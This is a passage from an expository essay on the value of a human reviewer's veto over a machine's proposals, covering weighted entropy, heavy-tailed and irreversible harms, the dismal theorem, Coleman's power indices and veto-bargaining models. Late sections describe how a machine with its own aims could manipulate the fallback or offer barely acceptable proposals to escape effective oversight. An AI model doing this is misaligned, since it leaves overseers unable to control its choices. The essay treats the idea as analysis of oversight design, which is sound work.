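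An invented outcome with a tiny but positive probability is more troublesome. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 trillion units adds 10,000 units per proposal to the veto's gain over running the machine unreviewed, and ordinary experience could not refute it. The gain over the best unreviewed policy would still be only 5 units, because anyone who believed in such a disaster would switch the machine off rather than run it unreviewed. This limits how much the reviewer's importance can be exaggerated, but a made-up risk could still persuade someone to give up a useful machine.

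People may also disagree about what outcomes are worth. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions are problematic when several independent objectives can't be reduced to one another. For example, a proposal might save a hospital money but put patients at risk, and people may not agree on how much risk a given saving justifies.

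People who disagree about how bad a disaster would be can still agree on what to do if their estimates fall on the same side of a break-even point. If one person puts the harm at 5,000 units and another at 5 million, both estimates are above 3,200, so they agree that the veto is worth more than searching 1,024 candidates. Both are also above 4,995, the threshold at which the machine shouldn't run unreviewed, so they agree on that too. Thresholds don't help when people disagree about whether an outcome is good or bad, because the same refusal then makes a positive difference by one person's values and a negative one by another's. Measuring the veto in bits doesn't avoid this disagreement, because the two people would also rank the outcomes differently.

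Howard raised a further limitation in a 1967 sequel. He thought most decision makers would want to see the probabilities of the different results as well as the expected value. The veto's average gain of 10 units comes from gaining nothing on 999 proposals and 10,000 units on one. Someone who could not survive a loss of 10,000 would value the veto at more than 10 units per proposal, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

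### Adding value to a count of bits

Some researchers have tried to keep the mathematics of information while taking account of what outcomes are worth. In 1968 Belis and Guiasu proposed giving each event a weight that reflects its importance. The resulting weighted entropy is

−Σ w(x) p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and w(x) is its weight, which cannot be negative. If every weight is 1, this is Shannon's entropy. Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov (2017), in *Weighted entropy*, explain the idea with two unlikely pieces of news, severe weather in a distant region and a fallen tree that has damaged cars near your own parking place. Both may carry the same number of bits, but the news about the tree is worth more to you.

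In the running example, if a disaster has a weight of 10,000 and an ordinary proposal a weight of 5, the weighted entropy of a perfect reviewer's answers is about 100. If disasters are less harmful and have a weight of only 10, it falls to about 0.1, while the ordinary entropy stays at 0.011 bits. Weighted entropy therefore depends on the stakes, which answers part of Howard's criticism.

Weighted entropy still doesn't measure what the reviewer achieves. Its value of 100 is roughly the 10 units of expected loss multiplied by the 10 bits of surprise in a refusal. If disasters were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times worse, the expected loss would still be 10 units, but the weighted entropy would double to about 200. And because the weights can't be negative, a windfall of 10,000 units counts the same as a loss of 10,000, so a reviewer who refused only windfalls would score as well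 as one who refused only disasters.

The weights also cause mathematical problems. Shannon's entropy has a branching property, which means that learning a result in stages gives the same total information as learning it all at once. Aggarwal and Picard, in *Functional Equations and Information Measures with Preference*, explain that Belis and Guiasu's measure loses this property unless one adds a further condition. The weight of a combined event is not the sum of the separate events' weights, and under one proposed rule it is their average. Aggarwal and Picard argue that the important quantity is the weight multiplied by the probability, which they call preference, and they build a measure on it. For the disaster in the running example, the preference is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which equals the perfect reviewer's gain over running without review. Belis and Guiasu's measure multiplies this useful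 figure by the surprise, which is the logarithmic term.

Theil (1980), in *Disutility as a Probability*, showed that weighted measures of this kind fit within ordinary information theory if one treats utilities or disutilities as probabilities. Weighting by value may therefore change the probabilities in the calculation but not the kind of calculation.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses another hybrid, by John Wentworth, which turns utilities into probabilities by making each extra unit of utility double an outcome's probability. One action's advantage over another in bits then equals its advantage in expected utility. By this count, the perfect veto is worth 10 bits more than unreviewed running. It would be worth 100 bits more if the same losses and benefits were measured in units a tenth as large, because the method only relabels units of utility as bits.

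A measure that is linear in utility can replace bits, so that twice the improvement gets twice the score. Dividing the improvement by the largest possible improvement gives a score between 0 and 1 for anything that does no harm. If the best achievable result in the running example is 8.2 units, the perfect veto alone scores 0.76 compared with running proposals without review, and search alone scores 0.24. This works only if the result has a known upper limit.

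Dividing the veto's gain by the standard deviation of the unreviewed results needs no such limit, but works badly for rare disasters. The occasional loss of 10,000 units makes that standard deviation about 316, so a gain of 10 scores only 0.03. A disaster ten times as large would raise both the gain and the standard deviation tenfold, so the score would still be 0.03.

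## Heavy-tailed and irreversible harms

Every disaster in the running example causes the same loss of 10,000 units. Real disasters differ in size, and in some fields a few cause most of the damage. How much a veto changes the outcome then depends mainly on whether the reviewer catches those few.

A common model for such harms is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

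P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^a

Here x₀ is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail exponent. When a = 1, losses above 1,000 units are a tenth as common as losses above 100. When a = 2, they are a hundredth as common.

The worst fraction p of losses are those larger than x₀p^(−1/a). Above any threshold, a Pareto distribution has the same shape as the whole, only scaled up. So if a is above 1, the average of these worst losses is p^(−1/a) times the overall average. Multiplying by p, because they make up only that fraction of the cases, gives their share of the total harm:

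share of the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Distribution of losses | Share from the worst 10% | Share from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 81% | 66% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 22% | 4.6% |
| Exponential (a thin tail) | 33% | 5.6% |

The most extreme cases account for most of the total harm only when a is close to 1. When a is 3, the worst 1 percent of cases make up a smaller share of the total than they would under an exponential distribution.

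Suppose the losses from disasters in the running example follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a = 1.1, and the average loss is still 10,000 units. Half of the disasters cause losses below about 1,700 units, while the worst 1 percent cause losses averaging nearly 660,000. A reviewer who catches every disaster except the worst 1 percent misses only 1 in 100, but the machine still loses about 1.6 units per proposal. If the reviewer instead catches only the worst 1 percent, the machine gains about 1.6 units per proposal, even though the reviewer misses 99 disasters in 100.

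A perfect reviewer still prevents an average loss of 10 units per proposal, but when harms are heavy-tailed, that benefit is concentrated in fewer refusals.

A heavy tail also makes the record of past disasters misleading. After 100 disasters, there is a 37 percent chance that none came from the worst 1 percent. The average loss in such a record would typically be about 3,500 units, and anyone relying on that average would conclude that the machine was worth running unchecked.

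When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the comparison no longer works. The average loss never converges as more losses are recorded, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. A reviewer's outcome difference would be infinite whether they caught a random 1 percent of disasters or a random 99 percent.

### How heavy real tails are

Wars are the classic case of heavy-tailed harm. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the standard dataset records 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War, against 7,900 in the median war between states. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) fitted a power law to the larger wars from 1823 to 2003 and found an exponent of 1.53 for the probability density, which makes the tail exponent a about 0.53. Clauset illustrates such distributions with human height. If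 Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.53 implies an infinite average number of deaths, which is impossible because the world's population is finite. The estimate also rests on only 51 wars. Some researchers divide deaths by world population, which makes wars appear to be getting less severe. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, for which there is little evidence. Researchers also dispute whether the decades since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. In Clauset's simulations, which assume that nothing has changed since 1823, 62 percent of histories contain a period at least as peaceful. The present peace would have to last about another century to count as good evidence of change.

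The exponent also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives density exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but about 2.5 for separate events within a war, so a is about 0.6 for wars and 1.5 for events. A reviewer who approves single attacks therefore faces a less heavy tail than one who decides whether to go to war, unless an attack could start a war.

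Records of computer break-ins show similar exponents, which are also disputed. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured how many people's identities each data breach exposed and found a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for organisations of different kinds and sizes. But *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes work by Edwards and colleagues, who fitted breach sizes with a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite mean. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal fitted large hacking breaches as well as a Pareto distribution with an upper limit, which must exist because the number of identities is finite.

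Financial losses from cyber incidents are also hard to estimate. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports that the average loss in some categories is about a hundred times the median. Tail estimates vary widely between types of incident, and some are consistent with an infinite mean.

Recorded losses from nuclear accidents have a heavier tail than the industry's safety assessments predict. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found a tail exponent of about 0.7 in the recorded losses, with no sign of a cut-off, whereas in the assessments the probability of losses beyond $1 billion quickly vanishes. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster will cost an estimated $170 billion, and argues that the largest nuclear accidents are too extreme even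 for a Pareto distribution. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents would underestimate the largest ones.

Setting an upper limit on losses makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the limit. With a at 0.7, making the largest possible loss ten times as large roughly doubles the average loss. Two analysts who agree on every recorded event could therefore value the same veto very differently if one thinks the largest possible loss is a thousand times what the other thinks it is.

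### Losses that nobody can undo

The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment of a billion dollars, but nobody can restore a family photograph once the only copy is deleted. A reviewer therefore has a reason to refuse some irreversible proposals even when approval has the higher expected value on current information.

Claude Henry made this argument in a 1974 paper, and Arrow and Fisher made it the same year in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop land when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. If people will learn more about those benefits later, preserving the land now lets them use what they learn. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.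 This value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

For example, suppose a machine proposes to delete an old archive with no backup. Deleting it saves 10 units of storage costs a year. There is a 1 in 4 chance that someone will need the archive next year, in which case it would be worth 60 units. The owner will find out at the start of that year whether anyone needs it.

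Deleting the archive now saves 10 units in each of the two years, or 20 in total. If the owner had to decide today whether to keep it for both years, deletion would look better, because keeping it has an expected value of a quarter of 60, or 15 units.

But an owner who refuses today can still decide next year, keeping the archive if someone needs it and deleting it otherwise. Refusal then has an expected value of ¼ × 60 + ¾ × 10, or 22.5 units, which is 2.5 more than deletion today. Without the chance to learn, refusal was worth 15 units, and the difference of 7.5 units is the quasi-option value.

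The result depends on deletion being irreversible and on the chance that someone will need the archive. If the owner could restore the archive at no cost, the best plan would be to delete it now and restore it if someone needed it, which is worth 32.5 units. Even when deletion is irreversible, deleting now is better if the chance that someone will need the archive is below 1 in 5. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses only expected values.

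Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. Sometimes people learn only by acting. If the only way to find out whether anyone needed the archive were to delete it and wait for complaints, the owner would learn nothing by refusing, and deletion would again be better, at 20 units to 15. A reviewer who refuses something "until we know more" should therefore be able to say where the knowledge will come from.

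### When one disaster ends everything

Suppose that a disaster in the running example shuts everything down instead of losing 10,000 units, so that no later proposal can bring in anything. The average loss per proposal then matters less than the chance of still being able to operate.

| Disasters the reviewer catches | Chance of surviving 1,000 proposals | Chance of surviving 10,000 proposals | Average number of proposals until the end |
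|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 100,000 |

As before, 1,000 unreviewed proposals have a 37 percent chance of containing no disaster. A reviewer who catches nine disasters in ten cuts the risk per proposal from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. One who caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's hired testers did, would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 proposals from 37 to 42 percent. With any fixed miss rate above zero, disaster is eventually certain if the proposals never stop.

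If the machine could otherwise run indefinitely, the veto is far more valuable than search. Catching nine disasters in ten makes the machine last ten times as long on average, so it produces ten times the total benefit. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates raises the benefit of an ordinary proposal from 5 units to 8.2, which multiplies the total by only 1.6. Matching the veto by search alone would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates per proposal.

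Over a short run, the order reverses. If the owner needs only 1,000 proposals, an unreviewed machine brings in about 3,160 units on average. A reviewer who catches nine disasters in ten raises that to about 4,750, and a perfect reviewer raises it to 4,995. The search brings in about 5,180 with no reviewer. If a disaster ends an enterprise that had little left to do, little is lost, unless the disaster also destroys something of value outside the enterprise, such as people's lives.

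### The dismal theorem

When harms have heavy tails, rare refusals can outweigh everything else a reviewer or a machine does, but they do not necessarily do so. Economists have debated a similar inference in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, under which the possibility of extreme losses can overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

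Suppose people have to estimate the spread of future consumption growth from a limited number of observations. For any given spread, growth might follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails. But people must allow for every spread that fits the evidence, and averaging over all of them gives Student's t-distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More observations make these tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as the normal distribution's.

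Weitzman also assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit therefore grows exponentially, while the probability of those outcomes falls only as a power law, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is infinite.

Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman sets a minimum below which consumption cannot fall. That minimum depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. In one of his examples, civilisation is worth 1,000 times consumption per person and has a 1 in 200 chance of ending. People should then be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If civilisation is worth 100 times consumption instead, his formulas give 33 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to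 the truth, or whether either is close.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to many uncertain situations. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops the reply by distinguishing two ways extremes can matter. Planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow building might consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the best distance changes a good deal but eventually settles, extremes matter but the planners still get an answer. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the best distance keeps growing, so the planners never get an answer.

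Heavy tails alone don't make the expected value of an extra unit infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, that also requires people's aversion to risk, on the usual scale, to be at least 1 plus the tail exponent. He estimated exponents of about 2.3 to 4.5 from economic collapses in many countries. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4. Nordhaus considers that higher than people normally show, and Weitzman uses only 2. But these collapses came from events such as wars and revolutions, so they may be a poor guide to an unprecedented change in the climate.

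Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroid, the damage it would do, however large, has no bearing on which policy to choose. Likewise, only harm that a refusal would prevent counts towards a veto's outcome difference.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered the first version of Nordhaus's reply. He agreed that the infinity is unrealistic, but argued that without it, the answer depends on exactly how the analyst limits the tail. This is true of the nuclear and cyber records, where raising the limit tenfold can double the average. Nordhaus is right that a heavy tail doesn't by itself make rare refusals dominate, but Weitzman is also right that we often can't rule it out from a record of past cases. Nordhaus's final version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011),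 concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

### Tiny risks and the case for refusing everything

Almost any proposal has some chance of causing a catastrophe. If the loss could be unlimited, a reviewer who multiplies probabilities by losses would have to refuse every proposal, however useful. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay this even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰. Weitzman himself asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally.

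If a catastrophe is treated as an infinite loss, expected value can't justify refusing a proposal. Refusing also has some tiny chance of leading to a catastrophe, so accepting and refusing both have an expected value of minus infinity and can't be ranked.

With a finite loss, there is a definite threshold for the chance of disaster. In the running example it was about 1 in 2,000, and if the loss were 10 billion units instead of 10,000, it would be 1 in 2 billion. To show with 95 percent confidence, from experience alone, that the risk is below that level would take about 6 billion proposals without a disaster. A reviewer could therefore approve a proposal with so much at stake only with some understanding of how the disaster might happen.

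Weitzman relies on this kind of understanding when he recommends judging each risk separately. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and past collisions, so they can estimate that the chance of a large impact is very low. He puts the chance of a climate catastrophe within two centuries at about 1 percent, roughly 10,000 times that of a large asteroid impact. For genetically modified crops, he argues that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, so an engineered plant is unlikely to take over in the wild. He admits that these comparisons may be little more than intuition, and his climate figure is very rough, but the comparisons do give reasons for treating one remote danger differently from another.

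Ignoring every unlikely event would also be a mistake. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5 percent or less. By that standard, most things people insure against are extremely unlikely, including car crashes and dying in a given year. He estimates that such outcomes account for half or more of the expected harm from climate change. A 1 in 50 risk is very different from a 1 in 10²⁰ risk, because people can often find evidence about the first.

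### When refusing is the dangerous choice

So far, refusal has always been safe in the running example. Suppose instead that 1 proposal in 1,000 is a rescue, which yields the usual 5 units if approved but loses 10,000 if refused. Another 1 in 1,000 is still a disaster if approved.

| Reviewer's policy | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | −5 |
| Refuse everything | −10 |
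| Toss a coin | −7.5 |
| Refuse only the disasters | 5 |

Refusing everything is now the worst of these policies. A reviewer who has learned nothing about a proposal should approve it, the opposite of the earlier advice. False rejections are also more harmful now. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of disasters and refuses 10 percent of everything else, including rescues, averages only 1.5 units, compared with 2.5 if refusal were always safe.

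A refusal can be dangerous when harm is already on its way, as it is for the unmanned ship heading for rocks. An air-defence crew that refuses to fire may let a missile through. Likewise, someone who refuses to deflect an asteroid because the rocket might explode accepts the collision.

Waiting can also be irreversible, in which case quasi-option value becomes an argument against delay. Weitzman estimates that about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 10 years, 35 percent after 100 and 20 percent after 1,000. Refusing to cut emissions until the science is clearer therefore has effects that last for centuries. But money spent on a new energy system cannot be fully recovered if the danger turns out to be small. A reviewer cannot keep both options open, and has to ask which loss would be harder to reverse and how soon better information will arrive.

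Some remedies have heavy tails of their own. Weitzman lists nuclear power, storing carbon in the ocean floor and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. If a machine proposed to cool the planet by geoengineering, both approving and refusing could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The reviewer would need to estimate both tails with almost no past cases to go on.

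## The power to prevent compared with the power to initiate

When approving and refusing are both dangerous, the best choice is often a third option, such as a small trial or a different plan. A veto doesn't let the reviewer supply one. The reviewer can reject a proposal and get the fallback instead, but the machine still chooses what to propose.

### Coleman's two indices

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, final version 1971), the mathematical sociologist Coleman distinguished two powers that a member of a voting body can have. The power to prevent action is the ability to defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, and the power to initiate action is the ability to make a proposal pass when it would otherwise fail.

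Both indices start from a list of every possible way the members could vote. The members who vote yes form a coalition, which wins if the proposal passes and loses if it fails. A member has a swing whenever a winning coalition would lose without that member. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, gives the definitions:

power to prevent = member's swings / number of winning coalitions

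power to initiate = member's swings / number of losing coalitions

The number of swings is the same in both measures because each swing pairs a winning coalition that includes the member with the losing coalition that remains when the member leaves.

The United Nations Security Council shows how much the power to prevent can differ from the power to initiate. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Except on procedural matters, a proposal needs nine yes votes and any permanent member can veto it. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, *Squaring the Circle?*, 2011). The calculation is simpler if we treat an abstention as a no vote, so that all five permanent members must vote yes.

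The Security Council's fifteen members can form 2¹⁵, or 32,768, coalitions. Only 848 contain all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. A permanent member's vote is decisive in all 848. An elected member's vote is decisive only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways.

| Member | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
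|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 848 | 1 | 0.027 |
| Elected | 84 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can stop any proposal, but switching its vote to yes would be enough to pass only 2.7 percent of failed proposals. This share, its power to initiate, is low mainly because four other countries also hold vetoes. If only one country had a veto and the Council still needed nine votes, that country's power to initiate would be about 25 percent.

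Coleman also measured the power of the whole body to act, which is the share of all coalitions that win. In the present Security Council, 848 of 32,768 coalitions win, or 2.6 percent. Coleman concluded that the original Council was almost unable to act and that enlarging it made it even less able to do so. Hosli and colleagues found that the share fell from 2.78 percent with the original 11 members to 2.59 percent with the present 15.

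These figures assume that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. But Hosli and colleagues note that members rarely vote no, partly because they bargain beforehand and seldom vote on a proposal that is likely to fail. If each member independently voted yes nine times in ten, a permanent member's switch to yes would be enough to pass about 16 percent of failed proposals. Its power to prevent would still be 1, because the voting rule lets it block any proposal however the others vote.

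### What a single index leaves out

The best-known measure of voting power, the Shapley-Shubik index, combines the power to prevent and the power to initiate into one number. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's score is the share of all possible orders in which that member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A permanent member of the Security Council scores 19.6 percent and an elected member 0.19 percent.

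That is a ratio of about 100 to 1. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) points out that the ratio is about 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index, which counts swings, and 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only coalitions that can't spare a member. Critics of a voting rule therefore have an incentive to cite one index and its supporters another. But none of these ratios shows that a permanent member acting alone can block nearly everything but achieve very little.

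In one group of ten people, anyone can set off a fire alarm, while a second group of ten acts only if all its members agree. The Shapley-Shubik index is one tenth for every person in both groups. By Coleman's measures, each person in the first group has a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of about 0.001. In the second group, the two figures are reversed.

Coleman had a deeper objection to the Shapley-Shubik index, which comes from a theory of how players divide a prize. As Leech reports, Coleman argued that most collective decisions, such as passing a law, have consequences that the members can't bargain over and share out. He accepted some exceptions, such as a party convention where the winning candidate's supporters divide the jobs among themselves.

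Coleman's indices also have a limitation here, because they depend only on votes and not on who writes the proposal. When a machine and a reviewer must both agree, only one of the four possible coalitions wins, so each party has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3.

### One take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, introduced a model that shows how much the power to write the proposal matters. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, describe its assumptions. The possible outcomes lie along a line, and each side has an ideal point on it. The proposer knows what the reviewer wants and makes a single offer. If the reviewer refuses, the fallback takes effect.

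Some American school districts, for example, need voters to approve the school board's budget. Suppose the board, as proposer, would ideally raise spending by $10 million, and the voters, as reviewer, would ideally raise it by $3 million. If the voters reject the budget, spending stays as it is, so the fallback is a rise of $0.

If the voters prefer whichever result is closer to their ideal, they will accept anything from 0 to 6, since 0 and 6 are both 3 away from what they want. The board therefore proposes 6, and the voters accept it. (The model assumes that they accept when the two results are equally good. Otherwise the board would have to offer very slightly less than 6.)

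Now suppose that a refusal cuts spending by $3 million, which moves the fallback to −3. That is 6 away from the voters' ideal, so they will accept any rise up to 9, and the board proposes 9. As long as the fallback is below the reviewer's ideal, the accepted proposal is

2 × reviewer's ideal − fallback

up to the proposer's own ideal.

| Fallback | Reviewer accepts | Accepted proposal | Distance from reviewer's ideal |
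|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 only | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| −3 | −3 to 9 | 9 | 6 |
| −4 | −4 to 10 | 10 | 7 |
| −10 | −10 to 16 | 10 | 7 |

Once the fallback is −4 or worse, the board gets everything it wants, just as it would if the voters had no veto. A worse fallback weakens the veto even though the voters' legal right to refuse, and their score of 1 for the power to prevent, are the same in every row. If the voters could write the proposal themselves without needing anyone's approval, they would get 3 whatever the fallback was.

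The value of the veto again depends on what it is compared with. With the fallback at 0, the voters end up 3 away from their ideal, whereas they would be 7 away if the board could decide alone. But they are no better off than if there had been no proposal, because the board gets the whole benefit of the agreement.

A proposer has a further advantage if it can influence the fallback, which is what happens when its proposal is refused. If the computer on an unmanned ship steers close to the rocks before it asks for approval to turn, the person watching will accept almost any turn that avoids them. That person can still refuse, so checking only who holds the veto would not reveal the problem.

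Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It makes the strong assumption that the proposer knows exactly what the reviewer will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, show that a proposer who is unsure typically does better by offering a menu of options, and that the reviewer may then get exactly what she wants. Reviewers therefore gain from keeping their preferences private, which is hard to do with a machine that records every answer. The model's assumption of a single offer also matters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, find that under certain conditions a proposer who can keep making offers gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback.

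### Formal and real authority

The voters in this example understand the budget as well as the board does. When reviewers know much less than the proposer, as is often the case, a full right to refuse may change nothing. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

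In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out how good various projects are. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. If the superior learns enough, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because their interests are close enough that she prefers it to doing nothing. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

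The same thing can happen in the running example. As it stands, a reviewer who can't tell one proposal from another should refuse them all. But suppose disasters become ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000 proposals. The average proposal then gains about 4 units, and the same reviewer should approve everything, disasters included. Because the machine is safer, it now has all the real authority over individual proposals. The reviewer could still stop a disaster, but can't tell which proposals would cause one.

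The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model has more power than a reviewer. When well informed, she can choose any project, while an equally well-informed reviewer can only refuse the one on offer. But a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, which gives her a reason to hand over formal authority as well.

### When keeping a veto is better than giving up control

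If the proposer knows much more than the reviewer, it might be better to let the proposer decide outright, which economists call full delegation. Wouter Dessein compared full delegation with keeping a veto, and Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, extended the comparison to reviewers who can choose the fallback in advance.

In the standard version of the problem, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only an expert knows it. The reviewer wants the decision to match that number. The expert wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, his bias. Neither side can pay the other. Suppose that b is 0.2 and the reviewer's loss is the square of the error.

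Under full delegation, the expert's bias makes every decision 0.2 too high, so the loss is always 0.04. This is smaller than the average loss of about 0.083 for a reviewer who ignores the expert and chooses 0.5 every time.

Adding a veto can lead to worse decisions. Suppose refusal leads to a decision of 0.3 and the expert proposes 0.4. If 0.4 is the expert's true favourite, the right decision must be 0.2. Since 0.3 is closer to 0.2 than 0.4 is, the reviewer refuses. But the expert can foresee this, so he changes what he proposes, and the reviewer then learns less from his proposals about the right decision.

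Dessein worked out when this loss of information outweighs the benefit of the veto. As Mylovanov restates the result, full delegation is strictly better if

b ≤ (1 − p₀)/3

where p₀ is the fallback. With a bias of 0.2, full delegation wins for any fallback up to 0.4. If the bias is larger than the formula allows, the veto wins, provided that the reviewer isn't too averse to risk. Risk matters because the error under full delegation is always exactly b, while under a veto it varies.

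Mylovanov shows that the veto works better if the reviewer can set the fallback. In this example the best fallback is 1 − b, or 0.8. The expert proposes his favourite whenever it is below 0.8, and otherwise proposes 0.8. The reviewer approves all of these proposals and would refuse anything higher. Her average loss falls to about 0.029, compared with 0.04 under full delegation. The improvement comes entirely from cases where the right decision is above 0.6, because the expert can no longer get a result above 0.8. When the right decision is below 0.6, he still gets his favourite, which is 0.2 too high.

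Giving the reviewer more choice would spoil this arrangement. If she could also replace a proposal with 0.5, she would do so when the expert proposed 0.6, because the right decision in that case would be 0.4. The expert would then stop proposing the decisions he prefers, and Mylovanov finds that both of them would do worse on average.

More generally, Mylovanov proves that a veto with a well-chosen fallback can match any other arrangement that involves no lotteries and no payments between the two sides. The result requires that the reviewer can commit to the fallback, and it excludes an expert who leans upwards when the right decision is low and downwards when it is high. Even then, the two sides could settle into a different equilibrium, because a veto usually has more than one.

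Dessein's case for full delegation depends on the expert always being wrong by the same modest amount. The machine in the running example is nearly always helpful but occasionally ruinous, and other models fit that pattern better. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino finds that a veto is better than delegation if it deters the agent from bad projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. This holds however far apart the two sides' preferences are.

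Risk aversion can also favour the veto. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei study an agent whose preferences don't depend on the facts he knows. They find that a veto is an optimal arrangement if the reviewer is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo. But in Dessein's model, the reviewer can predict exactly the error that full delegation will produce, so a cautious reviewer has a reason to prefer full delegation. Whether a cautious reviewer should want a veto therefore depends on whether the proposals or the fallback is more uncertain.

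### What a person with only a veto decides

A reviewer who understands the proposals can make sure that the result is never worse than the fallback, which in the running example is worth 0 units per proposal. A perfect reviewer ends up with 5 because the machine happens to make proposals worth about that much. If the machine had aims of its own and knew the reviewer's standard, it could offer proposals worth barely more than 0 and keep the rest of the benefit for those aims, much as the school board does. The reviewer would have no good reason to refuse any of them.

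A person with a veto decides whether each proposal goes ahead, which is enough to stop a disaster if refusal is safe and the danger is visible. But the person doesn't decide which options the machine considers, when it submits a proposal or what happens after a refusal. Similarly, a permanent member of the Security Council can block a peacekeeping mission but can't send one on the Council's behalf.

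A programmer who refuses one of Claude Code's plans can describe the task differently or write the code by hand. A colleague who can only approve or refuse the finished plan can block a bad one but can't ask for a better one.

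## Control by a veto that is never used

Some people hold a veto for years without refusing anything. Their answers carry no information, and their entropy-based responsibility score is zero. Yet a driving instructor with a second brake pedal may never touch it during a lesson, and most people would still say the instructor had some control over the car.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered a similar case in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A driver lets a car coast downhill and, being happy with its speed and direction, never touches the controls. As Carter explains, Frankfurt thinks the driver is still acting, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so fairly effectively. By contrast, a person's pupils dilate for a purpose when the light fades, but the person doesn't guide them, so the dilation isn't an action.

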